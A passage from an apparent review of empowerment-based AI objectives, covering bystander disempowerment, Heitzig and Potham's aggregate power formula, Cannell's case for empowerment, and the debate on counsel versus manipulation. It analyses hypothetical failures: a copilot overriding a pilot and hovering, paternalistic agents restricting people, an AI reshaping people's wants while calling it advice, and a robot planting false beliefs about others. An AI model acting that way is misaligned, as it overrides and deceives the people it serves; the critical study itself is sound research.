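Whether the last case counts as harm depends on the baseline. The bystander is no worse off than if the assistant had done nothing, but the paper counts her as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

The paper also proves a condition under which a bystander must lose overall. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits each, and takes them η more times per episode than the reference assistant, with later steps discounted. If everything else it does raises her empowerment by at most ε bits, she loses whenever ηδ > ε. For example, if η is 10 and δ is 0.3 bits, her loss of at least 3 bits outweighs gains of 2 bits elsewhere. The result is little more than adding up her gains and losses,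 and it doesn't depend on how much the user gains. It shows that her loss depends on how often the assistant takes such actions, as well as on whether the environment allows them. They arise, for example, where the assistant controls a narrow passage.

### Joint empowerment

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues had earlier proposed to improve coordination. The researchers tried this on 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Where it rose, it averaged only 2% higher than with a random assistant, according to an earlier version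 of the paper, so the remedy mainly prevented a loss.

Joint empowerment significantly raised the bystander's reward and lowered the user's, compared with an assistant that served only the user. In a layout that the paper describes in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues had reported in their 2025 abstract that extensions of empowerment to several people let an assistant "empower one person without harming another". The later results support the part about the bystander, but they also show that protecting the bystander makes the assistant less useful to the user.

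Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd. A plain sum of people's empowerment does not account for how it is distributed, so an assistant maximising that sum would take away a bystander's only binary choice if doing so gave the user slightly more than one extra bit, however many options the user already had.

### Adding up power across people

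Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power, the goal-based measure from the previous section, in a way that favours whoever has least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum has one term for each person, I is that person's power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, someone with no power adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2, and someone with 10 bits adds about 1/1,000. The aggregate power P rises as the sum falls. Someone with k reliable options has log₂ k bits, so with ξ = 1 their term is 1/k, and maximising P means maximising the harmonic mean of people's option counts.

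If we treat the two measures of power as interchangeable, a small example shows how this differs from joint empowerment. The best score in each column is in bold.

| User's power | Bystander's power | User's power only | Plain sum | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 3.5 | 0 | **3.5** | **3.5** | −0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | **0.50** |

An assistant that maximised P would reduce the user's empowerment by 0.5 bits to make the two people's empowerment equal, so it could reduce the user's empowerment more than an assistant that maximised joint empowerment would.

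Axioms determine the form of the equation, as they did for individual power. Everyone must count equally, and adding a person with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged. Transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Heitzig and Potham show that they could replace this last axiom and get the same formula by assuming instead that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person.

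Heitzig and Potham draw on Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. They cite Sen in support of a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. They don't list which capabilities matter most, because they think such a list is hard to compile. As a result, a choice between two desserts and a choice about whether to leave a violent home count equally if each is worth one bit.

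### The last binary choice

With ξ = 1, the formula never allows a robot to take away one person's last binary choice to benefit one other person who already has at least as much power. Suppose Ann has exactly 1 bit and Ben has 1 bit or more. Ann's term in the sum is 1/2 and Ben's is at most 1/2, so the sum is at most 1. If Ann loses her choice, her term rises to 1. However much Ben gains, his term stays above zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and aggregate power falls.

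The guarantee fails when two people benefit. If Ann, Ben and Carl have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking Ann's choice and raising Ben and Carl to 3 bits each reduces it to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the robot would favour the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that a last binary choice is safe from gains to k others who start with 1 bit each if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. More beneficiaries therefore require a larger ξ:

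| People who would gain | Smallest ξ that protects the last choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | about 10 |
| 8 billion | about 33 |

A value as high as 33 would have its own extreme effects. A robot using it would cut the power of more than seven billion people from 10 bits to 1 bit each to give one person with no power a tenth of a bit.

Even when only one other person would benefit, the guarantee covers only the complete loss of a choice. With ξ = 1, the robot would reduce Ann from 1 bit to 0.1 bits if this raised Ben from 1 bit to 4. If Ann has two possible goals and ζ is 2, her chance of getting the one she wants falls from 100% to about 73%.

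Heitzig and Potham relate the protection of a last choice to minimal individual rights, an idea they take from Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. In the 2026 paper they use this idea to defend a level of inequality aversion that they accept may seem extreme. The connection is fairly loose, because a right usually protects a particular choice, such as whether to have an operation, whereas the formula protects an amount of choice. Under the formula, someone with a thousand other options could lose the choice about the operation with almost no effect on the total, while someone whose only choice is between two desserts would keep that choice.

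### Time and uncertainty

A robot that plans ahead also has to compare power now with power later, and safe outcomes with risky ones. Heitzig and Potham define long-term power as

L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ 2^(−η × Pₜ))^ρ ]

Pₜ is aggregate power t steps from now, γ discounts the future, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η sets how strongly the robot avoids periods of low power, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. The axioms would also allow a robot that was indifferent to both or sought them out. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion because they want the robot to keep power steady and predictable.

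Suppose Ann has 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow, while Ben has 2 today and 1 tomorrow. Alternatively, both have 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow. Each person gets the same amounts either way, but the total is steadier in the first case. Without discounting, the robot is indifferent between the two cases when ξ and η are both 1, and it prefers the first only if η is above 1. Heitzig and Potham required η to be above 1 in 2025, but their 2026 version allows any η above zero.

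The objective penalizes uncertainty in a similar way. If an action leads to an aggregate power of 0 or 3 bits with equal probability, the average is 1.5 bits. But with η = 1, the robot rates this gamble no higher than a guaranteed 0.83 bits if ρ = 1, or 0.49 bits if ρ = 2.

The guarantee that protects a person's last choice applies to power at a single moment, but the robot chooses between whole futures, so adding up over time weakens that protection. Suppose Ann and Ben have 1 bit of power each, and the robot can permanently raise Ben to 10 bits by first leaving Ann with no choice for a while. The sum (lower is better) is 1.5 during that period and about 0.5 afterwards, compared with 1 throughout if the robot does nothing. With γ = 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the robot would leave Ann without any choice for up to 68 steps.

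Heitzig and Potham also consider scoring each person's whole life first and then combining the scores. This wouldn't help Ann, because the two orders of calculation rank futures identically when ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and everyone's future has the same discount.

### When the robot splits resources unequally

The formula usually favours equal shares. Suppose a robot has ten units of money to divide between Ann and Ben, and each unit buys one reliable binary choice:

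| Ann | Ben | Aggregate power, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | **4.0** |
| 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | about 0 |

Heitzig and Potham show that the robot splits a resource equally whenever power rises in proportion to it or with diminishing returns. The robot can favor an unequal split when the resource is worth much more in large amounts. In one of their examples, there is one unit to divide, and a person's power in bits is the square of her share. An equal split gives Ann and Ben a quarter of a bit each, for an aggregate of −0.75. The robot instead gives everything to one of them, because 1 bit and 0 bits produce a higher aggregate of −0.58. In a variant where very small shares are especially harmful, it gives about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

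A medicine that works only as a full course is a realistic case of this kind, and giving the whole course to one person may well be right. But the outcome depends on how scarce the resource is. With two units to divide instead of one, the equal split gives each person a full bit and scores highest. Raising ξ to 4 makes the robot split even a single unit. When giving everything to one person scores highest, the formula gives no reason to prefer Ann over Ben, and a robot that maximises softly would in effect choose between them at random.

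### How little the most powerful count

With ξ = 1, the value of an extra option is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number a person already has. In Heitzig and Potham's example, one person has many options and a second has twice as many. If the first loses one option, the second has to gain at least five to make up for it.

The effect becomes drastic when the gap between people is larger. The robot would cut Ben from 20 bits to 5, or from about a million options to 32, to raise Ann from 1 bit to 1.1. Heitzig and Potham intend to give the most powerful people very little weight, because their main concern is disempowerment. It is reasonable to care more about someone with two options than about someone with a million, but it is harder to defend taking nearly all of one person's options for a gain that the other might not notice.

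Some of this loss would show up elsewhere in the calculation. A surgeon's options include saving patients, so the patients' power also falls if the surgeon can no longer operate. The formula counts that fall at full weight if the robot's model includes the connection. Options that matter only to the person who has them don't get this protection.

### Options used to harm others

Some options let people reduce the options of others. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality, but they don't analyse this case formally.

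The formula supports their expectation only when the recipient is already fairly powerful. Suppose a tool would give Ann one more bit of power, but she could also use it to take away Ben's only binary choice. If the robot considers just one later moment and η and ρ are 1, it gives her the tool whenever the chance that she will use it against Ben is below 2^(−ξ × I), where I is Ann's power beforehand. With ξ = 1:

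| Ann's power beforehand | The robot hands over the tool if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100% |
| 1 bit | 50% |
| 3 bits | 12.5% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

If Ann has no power, the robot gives her the tool unless she is certain to use it against Ben, because gaining her first binary choice counts for as much as Ben losing his last. Raising ξ makes the robot more cautious in the other rows but doesn't change the first row.

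The robot may also misjudge the danger, because it doesn't infer which goal Ann has. If one in a hundred of her possible goals involves harming Ben, the robot puts the chance of harm at around 1%, even if Ann has threatened him, unless the threat changes its model of how she behaves. Updating the weights on her goals, an extension Heitzig and Potham suggest, would help. Leaving harmful goals off the list of possible goals would stop them from adding to Ann's power, but the robot would then underestimate the danger, because it uses the same list to predict what she will do.

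### Who is in the sum?

Heitzig and Potham note that their approach is likely to raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human, but don't try to answer them. These questions matter a great deal for this formula because every person adds a positive amount to a sum that the robot tries to reduce. If Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, aggregate power is 0 bits. If Ben dies and the robot stops counting him, aggregate power rises to 1 bit. The dead therefore have to stay in the sum as people without power. Heitzig and Potham keep them there implicitly by fixing the list of people in advance.

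Births are harder to handle. If the robot adds a child to the list at birth, a child who will have 5 bits of power lowers the total, so the robot has a reason to prevent births. If the list already includes the child as a person with no power, the birth raises the total, so the robot has a reason to encourage as many births as the list allows.

Anyone who isn't on the list has no direct protection, like the bystander in Disempower-Grid. If everyone is on the list, an assistant gives its user no more weight than a stranger, and few people would buy such an assistant. Heitzig and Potham sketch a compromise in which the robot works for its user but may take only actions that aren't expected to lower aggregate power in the long run. They warn that such constraints can leave the robot with no permitted action. If some action is permitted, the constraint could restrain the meeting-room assistant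 without making it work for the whole office. But because the constraint applies to aggregate power, the assistant could still take away one colleague's last choice if two others gained enough. Heitzig and Potham's only experiment so far involved a single person, so it doesn't test how the formula works when people's options conflict.

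## What if people want to give up some of their options?

People narrow their own options all the time. Someone who spends her savings, has a child or boards a long flight can no longer do some things she could do before. An agent that judges her situation by how much she can still do counts each of these choices as a loss, even if making that choice was why she wanted the options.

### Cannell's argument for empowerment

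Jacob Cannell argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that an agent with this objective would still serve people well over the long run. Suppose one person hopes to write novels thirty years from now and another hopes to found a hospital. For most of those years, both benefit from health, money, knowledge and friends. The further away their goals are, the longer their best plans look alike. Cannell claims that, for most reasonable goals, the plan that serves the goal and the plan that maximises empowerment converge as the planning horizon grows.

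According to Cannell, evolution relied on the same overlap. People have children roughly 100 billion cycles of brain activity after they are born (100 cycles a second for 32 years), and no brain could plan through all of them. Evolution instead gave people drives to seek things that are useful along the way, such as status and knowledge.

An AI looking after someone's distant future faces a similar problem. A small error in its model of her values grows over time, and the values themselves change. Locking in a slightly wrong description of them could be disastrous, but if the AI gave her resources and abilities, she could use them for whatever she came to value. So Cannell thinks a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." The "almost" in the title refers to Cannell's exceptions for sexual attraction and short-term pleasures.

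The argument is most convincing for the early part of a plan. Turner and colleagues' results support the idea that having more options helps with most goals, but they don't show that the best plan never gives options up. The novelist and the founder can both save for decades, but the founder eventually has to spend the money on a hospital.

### The copilot that kept hovering

The lander experiment by Du and colleagues shows that an agent can get in the way when a person wants to give up options. Their copilot received a bonus for the variety of places where the craft could end up. As they raised the weight on that bonus, the copilot focused more on keeping the craft steady, and when the weight was too high, it tended to override the player and hover. They describe this failure but give no landing rates for it.

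The bonus explains why. Landing gives up almost all of it, because a craft that could have ended up in many places now stays where it is. The copilot also estimated the bonus from random commands, without accounting for whether it would let the player carry them out. The estimate therefore included landing sites that the copilot was keeping her from reaching.

In the discussion of Cannell's essay, a critic cited this result as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replied that most machine-learning systems fail with some settings, and that this one worked with others. Cannell also thought the game was too short to be a fair test, and that a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land safely if fuel were limited and the pilot had years left to live after landing.

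The first reply is true, but it greatly limits what the experiment supports. At the setting that worked, the bonus had a tiny weight, and the reason to land came from the separate reward for landing. The experiment therefore supports adding empowerment to another objective, as Du and colleagues did, but not replacing that objective with empowerment.

A longer horizon would help, but less than Cannell suggests. Suppose a hovering craft can reach eight landing sites, worth 3 bits, and a pilot who has landed can walk to four places, worth 2 bits. A far-sighted copilot will land before the fuel runs out. But if it adds up the pilot's options over time, it gains an extra bit for every step it waits, so it will land at the last safe moment. It will also choose the site with the most places to go afterwards, even if she wanted a different one.

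Copilots that don't use empowerment can also hover. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) tested such copilots with eight players of the same game. With an ordinary copilot, 13.8% of games ran out of time without a landing, which never happened when people flew alone. With a version designed to intervene selectively, the figure was 0.1%, and players landed at the right site in 91.7% of games. So a copilot can block a landing just because it has too much control. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, however, hovering appeared as the weight on the bonus rose, and the bonus rewards hovering. The objective is therefore the source of the problem, although the setting and the horizon affect how often it appears.

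### Savings, a submarine and a protest

The same critic also gave everyday examples of people giving up options on purpose. Tourists pay to go deep underwater in a submarine, where they can do very little and depend on the vessel to survive. An environmentalist volunteers to be tied to a tree during a protest. Cannell added another example in reply, someone who spends $100 on a good meal.

Cannell saw the meal as a real conflict, because an agent that cared only about long-term empowerment would always prefer saving the money. It would also need a model of what people enjoy in the short term. But Cannell thought most choices that seem to give up empowerment convert one kind into another. A submarine trip costs money, but it brings knowledge and a good story, which may strengthen friendships.

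This works for some purchases. An evening out with colleagues may well lead to more opportunities than the money would have. But it makes the agent's approval depend on a side effect. A tourist who wants to see the ocean floor alone and never talk about it gains far fewer opportunities than one who tells everyone, though she may want the trip just as much. The agent would have a reason to discourage only her.

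The example of the protester supports Cannell more than the critic allowed. Her protest is effective because she cannot leave, so nobody can fell the tree without hurting her. A measure that covers only where she can go shows a loss of options, but one that includes what happens to the tree may show a gain. If the protest cannot succeed and she joins only because she thinks it is right, the second measure also shows a loss.

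### A person who wants to die

Death ends all of a person's options, so an agent that maximises her empowerment has the strongest possible reason to prevent it. Cannell counted this in the proposal's favour and expected any well-designed AI to prevent suicide. He imagines a man called Bob who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Bob would have wanted someone to protect him before this happened, and even afterwards he would probably accept a treatment that removed the tumour's effects. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would choose relief from their suffering instead, if they believed it was possible.

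That is a good argument for helping Bob, but it rests on what Bob would want, which is not part of an empowerment objective. An agent with that objective would also stop someone from ending their life when nobody can relieve their suffering and they meet every condition for assisted dying in a country that allows it. One critic imagined a person who, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, calmly decides that this is enough. The agent would have the same reason to stop her as to stop Bob, though their cases differ in nearly every way that matters to most people.

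How strongly the agent resists depends on how it combines people's power. Cannell suggested that an agent serving all of humanity might accept some of these deaths, because they would hardly change the total. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a very different result. Suppose a thousand people have 10 bits of power each, and ξ is 1. If one of them dies and stays in the sum as a person with no power, aggregate power falls by about 1 bit, the same drop as if all thousand people had their options halved.

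### Fun and relief from suffering

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection in the discussion and in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Cannell had described fun, curiosity and social status as forms of empowerment. Byrnes said this could mean either that people want empowerment and learn that fun helps them get it, or that evolution made people want fun for its own sake because ancestors who wanted it tended to end up with more options. He accepted the second reading and rejected the first, since children play long before they could know that play is useful. Cannell mostly agreed.

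If the second reading is right, having fun and avoiding suffering matter to people even when they aren't useful. An agent that values only empowerment has no reason to help with either in those cases. Suppose a patient can take a drug that ends her pain but leaves her too drowsy to work or drive. The agent counts the drowsiness as a loss, but it counts the pain only to the extent that it limits what she can do. If she can work and drive despite the pain, the agent has a reason to withhold the drug.

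Byrnes expects such cases to become more common as agents become more capable. Friendship and beauty may usually go along with empowerment, but an agent that is very good at increasing empowerment will find the situations where they don't. Cannell replied that a model of people's short-term pleasures would protect these things. This answers the objection only by adding back, at least for the short term, the model of human values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Cannell also argued that an AI planning for the distant future will end up relying on empowerment anyway, so what matters is whose empowerment it pursues.

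### Fences and addictive drugs

Removing one option sometimes protects other options. One critic listed fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that keep people away from live wires. These all restrict people, but most people are glad to have them. Cannell answered that empowerment also favours them, because injury and addiction take away far more options than a fence does.

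Ordinary empowerment can't support this answer, because it is calculated for the best possible mix of actions. Someone who gains an option can still use her old mix, so the new option can't lower her empowerment unless it changes what her other actions do. By the same reasoning, removing an option with a fence can't raise it. A fence helps only people who might fall by mistake, and empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

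Individual power, the goal-based measure, can support it. Suppose a child has eight goals around the house and a ninth, jumping down the stairs. With a fence she is sure of reaching any of the eight, which gives her 3 bits. Without it, she can reach all nine, but whatever she is doing there is some chance that she falls and fails. With ζ = 2 and no discounting:

| Chance of a fall without the fence | Power without the fence | Power with the fence |
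|---|---|---|
| 0% | **3.17** | 3 |
| 5% | **3.02** | 3 |
| 10% | 2.87 | **3** |

The fence is worthwhile if the risk is above about 5.7%. The critic objected that an agent would therefore need a model of human irrationality, and that building one is most of the difficulty of aligning AI. Cannell disagreed, arguing that even though the child doesn't understand the fence, the agent can work out that she needs it from its own, better understanding of the world. But to do that, the agent has to predict how often she will fall, so it still needs a model of her mistakes.

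Errors in that model lead to paternalism, where the agent restricts people for their own good when they would rather decide for themselves. An agent that overestimates how careless adults are will fence them in too. The same calculation makes the agent stricter as people gain options. If a person has 1,000 goals and one of them puts all the others at risk, the agent does better to remove that goal once the risk exceeds about 0.05%. People with a lot to lose may well want more protection, but few would accept a ban on everything with a one in 2,000 chance of serious harm.

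Heitzig and Potham expect similar caution from their robot. If it cares about a person's future power, it won't give her something she could hurt herself with unless it believes she most probably won't do so. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't analyse it formally.

### What a discount rate can and cannot repair

A designer might try to solve the spending problem by changing how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with a short horizon ignores later losses and may hover or block a corridor, while one with a long horizon has a reason to keep people saving. Cannell suggested matching the agent's discount rate to people's own, but warned that too much discounting undermines the argument that different goals call for the same plan.

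Discounting can't solve the problem alone. Suppose a person's options are proportional to her savings, so that spending half of them reduces her options by 1 bit in every month from now on. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per month, the agent counts a total loss of 100 bits. At 0.9 the loss is 10 bits, and at 0.5 it is 2. Lowering γ shrinks the loss but never turns it into a gain, because the agent gives no value to what she buys. If it valued the purchase at the equivalent of 20 bits, it would approve it at 0.9 and oppose it at 0.99. Changing γ can therefore change the agent's decision only if the agent also estimates what spending is worth to her.

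Byrnes argued that an agent which always wants people to have more options later never wants them to use those options now, so "the 'later' never arrives". Cannell proposed using a fixed date, with an agent that maximises people's empowerment in 2048 and doesn't care how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the problem.

Until 2048, however, the agent would still oppose any spending that left people with fewer options in that year, so someone who died in 2046 would have saved for nothing. From 2049 it would have no reason to protect anyone's options. Cannell presented the fixed date as a simple illustration and preferred a continuous schedule with a learned discount rate and a learned model of short-term enjoyment.

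That combination assumes that short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones, which seems plausible for meals and films. But the hardest cases are immediate wishes with permanent effects, such as landing now, spending everything or dying. In these cases the two parts of the objective conflict, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Combining empowerment with goal inference

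Most people in this debate support some mixture, as Du and colleagues did. One of Cannell's critics considered an agent that increases a person's options until it detects that she means to commit to something, then helps her do it, but doubted that this would work well. Byrnes suspects that a good enough account of what people value would make the empowerment term unnecessary or even harmful, since an agent that cared about human flourishing would give people options whenever that helped them flourish.

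Heitzig and Potham suggest the most precise version. Their robot normally counts every possible goal equally. They propose replacing this with a changing estimate of how likely each goal is:

I(s) = log₂ Σ w(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

Here w(g) is the robot's current probability that the person has goal g, and C(s, g) is still her discounted chance of reaching it. The robot starts with no idea which goal she has and updates w(g) as it watches her. It remains a purely empowering agent if it never learns, and becomes an ordinary assistant if it learns quickly. A designer can choose anything in between by adjusting how fast it learns and unlearns.

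Suppose the lander's player wants to land at one of two sites, each ten steps away, and can't take off again. Let ζ be 2 and γ be 0.99, and suppose the robot compares only her power before and after landing. In the air, she can reach either site with a discounted chance of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Squaring this gives a weighted sum of about 0.82, whatever the weights are. After landing at the left site, the sum is just w(left). So the robot has a reason to land there only if it is more than 82% sure that she wants that site, and with even weights it would rather hover.

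Heitzig and Potham's measure partly guards against endless hovering. It uses the person's chance of success given what the robot will really do, so a robot that never landed would have to give both sites a value of zero. But a robot that expects to land later can still delay landing.

A lower γ makes the robot less patient. At 0.95 it only needs to be 36% sure, so with even weights it would land at a random site without learning anything about her.

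Learning also brings back the errors of goal inference. Heitzig and Potham originally avoided estimating people's goals because goals change, predictions are uncertain, and behaviour may not reveal which goal a person has. A player who steers left may want the left site, or may want the right one and be bad at steering. Suppose she presses the wrong direction 30% of the time. If the robot uses this error rate and keeps γ at 0.99, it waits until it has seen two more commands for one side than for the other. It is then about 84% confident, and it lands at the wrong site in about 16% of games. If it wrongly assumes an error rate of 10%, it is 90% confident after a single command, so it lands at once and is wrong in 30% of games.

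Unlearning lets the weights drift back towards even, which protects a player who changes her mind in the air, but it can't undo a landing. Before an irreversible step, the robot could ask her instead of relying on her steering. If she answers correctly 90% of the time, one answer takes the robot from even weights to 90% confidence, which is enough for it to land.

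## Can options be protected when people's wants can be shaped?

Asking a person what she wants before taking an irreversible step protects her only if the agent hasn't already shaped her answer. An agent could leave every option open, without lying about any of them, and still talk her into wanting the one that suits its objective. Most measures of human options would show no loss, because they track how well she could achieve each goal, not how she came to want it.

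### How persuasion changes the score

Suppose a person can reliably get either tea or coffee, which gives her 1 bit of individual power, the goal-based measure. If an agent persuades her never to want coffee again, she still has 1 bit, because she could still get coffee if she wanted it. The score therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the persuasion. Ordinary empowerment stays at 1 bit for the same reason.

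Persuasion can raise scores that depend on what a person actually wants. Someone who has two reliable buttons, one green and one red, and presses green nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment. An agent could raise this to one bit by convincing them to like red just as much.

Weighting each goal by how likely she is to have it, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, creates a similar incentive. Suppose she can always get tea, and her only other goal is to climb a mountain, which she would manage half the time. With even weights and ζ = 2, her power is −0.68 bits. If the robot talks her out of climbing, so that tea has a weight of 90%, her power rises to −0.11 bits. Talking her out of climbing may well be easier than helping her climb, since the robot would have to raise her chance of reaching the top from 50% to 92% for the same gain in power.

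### Counsel and manipulation

An obvious remedy is to forbid manipulation and allow honest advice, but Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can define the difference precisely enough. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for a definition that would still work if an AI had a reason to get around it. His example is an AI whose goals are to make people feel good and to respect their norms. He worries that it would slowly change those norms until people approved of a future of drugged bliss.

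Byrnes thinks the everyday distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will. Other people's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, and we treat this as a property of the person rather than a limit on what we know. When the details vary but the result is always the same, as when someone reaches for her coffee and ends up drinking it, we say she wants the result. Her wanting then seems to start the action without having a cause itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will instead and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed.

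But everyone's wants have causes. Honest advice, hormones and upbringing also change what people want, and an observer who knew enough could trace any action past the person's will to earlier causes. On this view, the better an AI can predict someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether she is acting freely. Byrnes compares the AI to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who never wonders how to let the rocks express themselves. He expects capable AIs to develop concepts that match the world, so a rule that relies on a confused concept may not restrain them.

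He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. People who are good at influencing others usually think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI could likewise keep its rule against manipulation while classifying everything it does as helpful advice.

Several commenters objected that one can describe manipulation without appealing to free will. One of them defined deception as causing someone to hold false beliefs and act on them to the deceiver's advantage. That covers Bob and the button, but not the harder case of an AI that changes what people want by telling them only true things. Byrnes also considers defining an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means, but a person brainwashed into loving paperclips who then pursues them cleverly still fits that definition. His argument gives good reason to distrust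 the everyday concept, but it doesn't prove that no better one exists, and he offers it only as his current guess.

### Comparing with an agent that does nothing

In 2024 Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, proposed a stopgap that would penalise the AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, because plain facts can change what a person wants.

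Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to what people want for its own sake, not to their plans for getting it. He gave the example of driving home, finding the road closed and taking a detour, which changes the route but not the wish to be at home. Similarly, the AI can tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying he may have overstated his objection. He still couldn't use the proposal, because he doesn't know how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract motivation.

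The distinction allows most everyday advice, but it rules out the stories about pigs, even though they may be true and many people would be glad to have heard them. The comparison also treats whatever would have happened without the AI as acceptable. If advertising would have made someone want a new car anyway, the AI must not try to change that wish.

Byrnes considers another way to distinguish counsel from manipulation. Counsel would move a person towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulation would move her away from it. He thinks this is worth exploring, but asks whether the reflection would lead to a single conclusion, and whether a person given infinite time might go mad.

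A commenter described a third comparison, based on work by the research group ARC. Roughly, the AI acts only if most of the person's future selves, across all the actions it could have taken, would approve. Suppose it has ten possible actions, and one is to show her an advert so persuasive that she comes to want a world full of paperclips. Only the self who saw the advert would approve, so the AI doesn't show it. But it is hard to decide how much weight each action should get. If the AI could show a hundred versions of the advert and every action counted equally, most of her future selves would want paperclips and approve of the advert.

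### Indifference and limited impact

An AI could also give people information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he also wants AIs to explain difficult new ideas, especially about making more advanced AI safe, and he doubts that an AI can do this without caring whether people understand. He would rather have a "disagreeable nerd" that notices when people are confused and looks for better ways to clear up the confusion. Because beliefs and wants affect each other, such an AI can't be indifferent to what people come to want.

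One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. This answers much of the objection, since a teacher can want students to follow an argument without minding whether they accept it. But the AI could still choose which evidence to present. If it carefully explained ten facts on one side and none on the other, it could change people's minds even if they understood every word. Another commenter pointed out that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory feels just like the disagreeable nerd.

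Limiting the AI's impact doesn't separate good influence from bad either. Changing someone's goals usually has large effects, so a penalty on impact would discourage it. But telling someone she has a treatable disease may change her life far more than talking her into blue shoes. Byrnes also dismisses attainable utility preservation because it assumes people's choices have no earlier causes. This dismissal seems hasty, since the formula needs only predictions of what the agent could achieve after each action. A more serious limit of the method, which Turner acknowledged, is that it discourages manipulation only when manipulation would give the agent power.

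Byrnes read Cannell's essay on empowerment as suggesting that an AI would learn to avoid being manipulated and could then apply the same idea to people. Cannell answered that the passage was about technical details in the definition of empowerment, and that an AI seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous. Cannell also conceded that empowerment is not the absence of manipulation, and that an AI maximising human empowerment might find manipulating people the best way to increase their long-term potential. According to Cannell, any approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. But some objectives make this trade-off worse than others. In the example of the mountain, the robot earns a direct reward for persuasion only if the score weights her goals by how likely she is to have them.

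### Where people end up

Turner judges manipulation by its results. If an adviser would get a shopper to buy blue shoes whatever colour she first preferred, the adviser is probably manipulating her. This test only compares what would happen to people who start out wanting different things, so it doesn't depend on free will.

Non-obstruction, which requires that switching an agent on leaves a person no worse able to achieve any goal in a chosen set, turns this into a calculation. It measures how well she does by her first preference, provided the model of her behaviour includes how she would respond to persuasion. The two versions can disagree. Suppose four shoppers want blue, red, black and green shoes:

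| What the adviser does | Do all four buy the same colour? | Does anyone do worse by her first preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks everyone into blue | Yes | Yes, three of them |
| Talks each into a colour that another shopper wanted | No | Yes, all four |
| Praises each shopper's choice, although the shoes don't fit | No | Only if she wanted shoes that fit |
| Warns truthfully that every pair except the blue falls apart in rain | Yes | Only if she cared about nothing but colour |

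Checking whether everyone ends up in the same place catches an adviser who pushes all the shoppers one way, but it misses the second and third advisers and flags the fourth, who helped the shoppers. Measuring results by each shopper's first preference can give the right answer in all four cases, but only if we correctly describe what she wanted. "Red shoes" and "red shoes that last" lead to opposite verdicts on the warning. Turner's test therefore still requires the distinction that Harms draws between values and plans.

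Neither version distinguishes good changes in what a person wants from bad ones. A student who starts university wanting to be a lawyer and comes to love biology does worse when judged by her original preference, just as she would if a cult had recruited her.

Slow changes are also hard to catch. Suppose that each month an AI wins over 5% of the people who still disagree with it. After a year, it has won over 46% of those who disagreed at the start. If the test resets each month to people's current preferences, it shows only a small effect each time. But a test that keeps using their original preferences holds people to wants they may have outgrown for good reasons.

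The test could still be useful for monitoring. A company could check whether users who start with different opinions tend to hold the same opinion after using a chatbot. This would reveal a chatbot that pushes everyone toward one opinion, but not one that flatters each user.

### Misleading people about one another

An agent can also steer people by changing what they expect of each other. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if this would enable them to achieve more than correct beliefs would. They think this could happen in coordination problems and in dilemmas where each person's best choice leads to a bad result for everyone.

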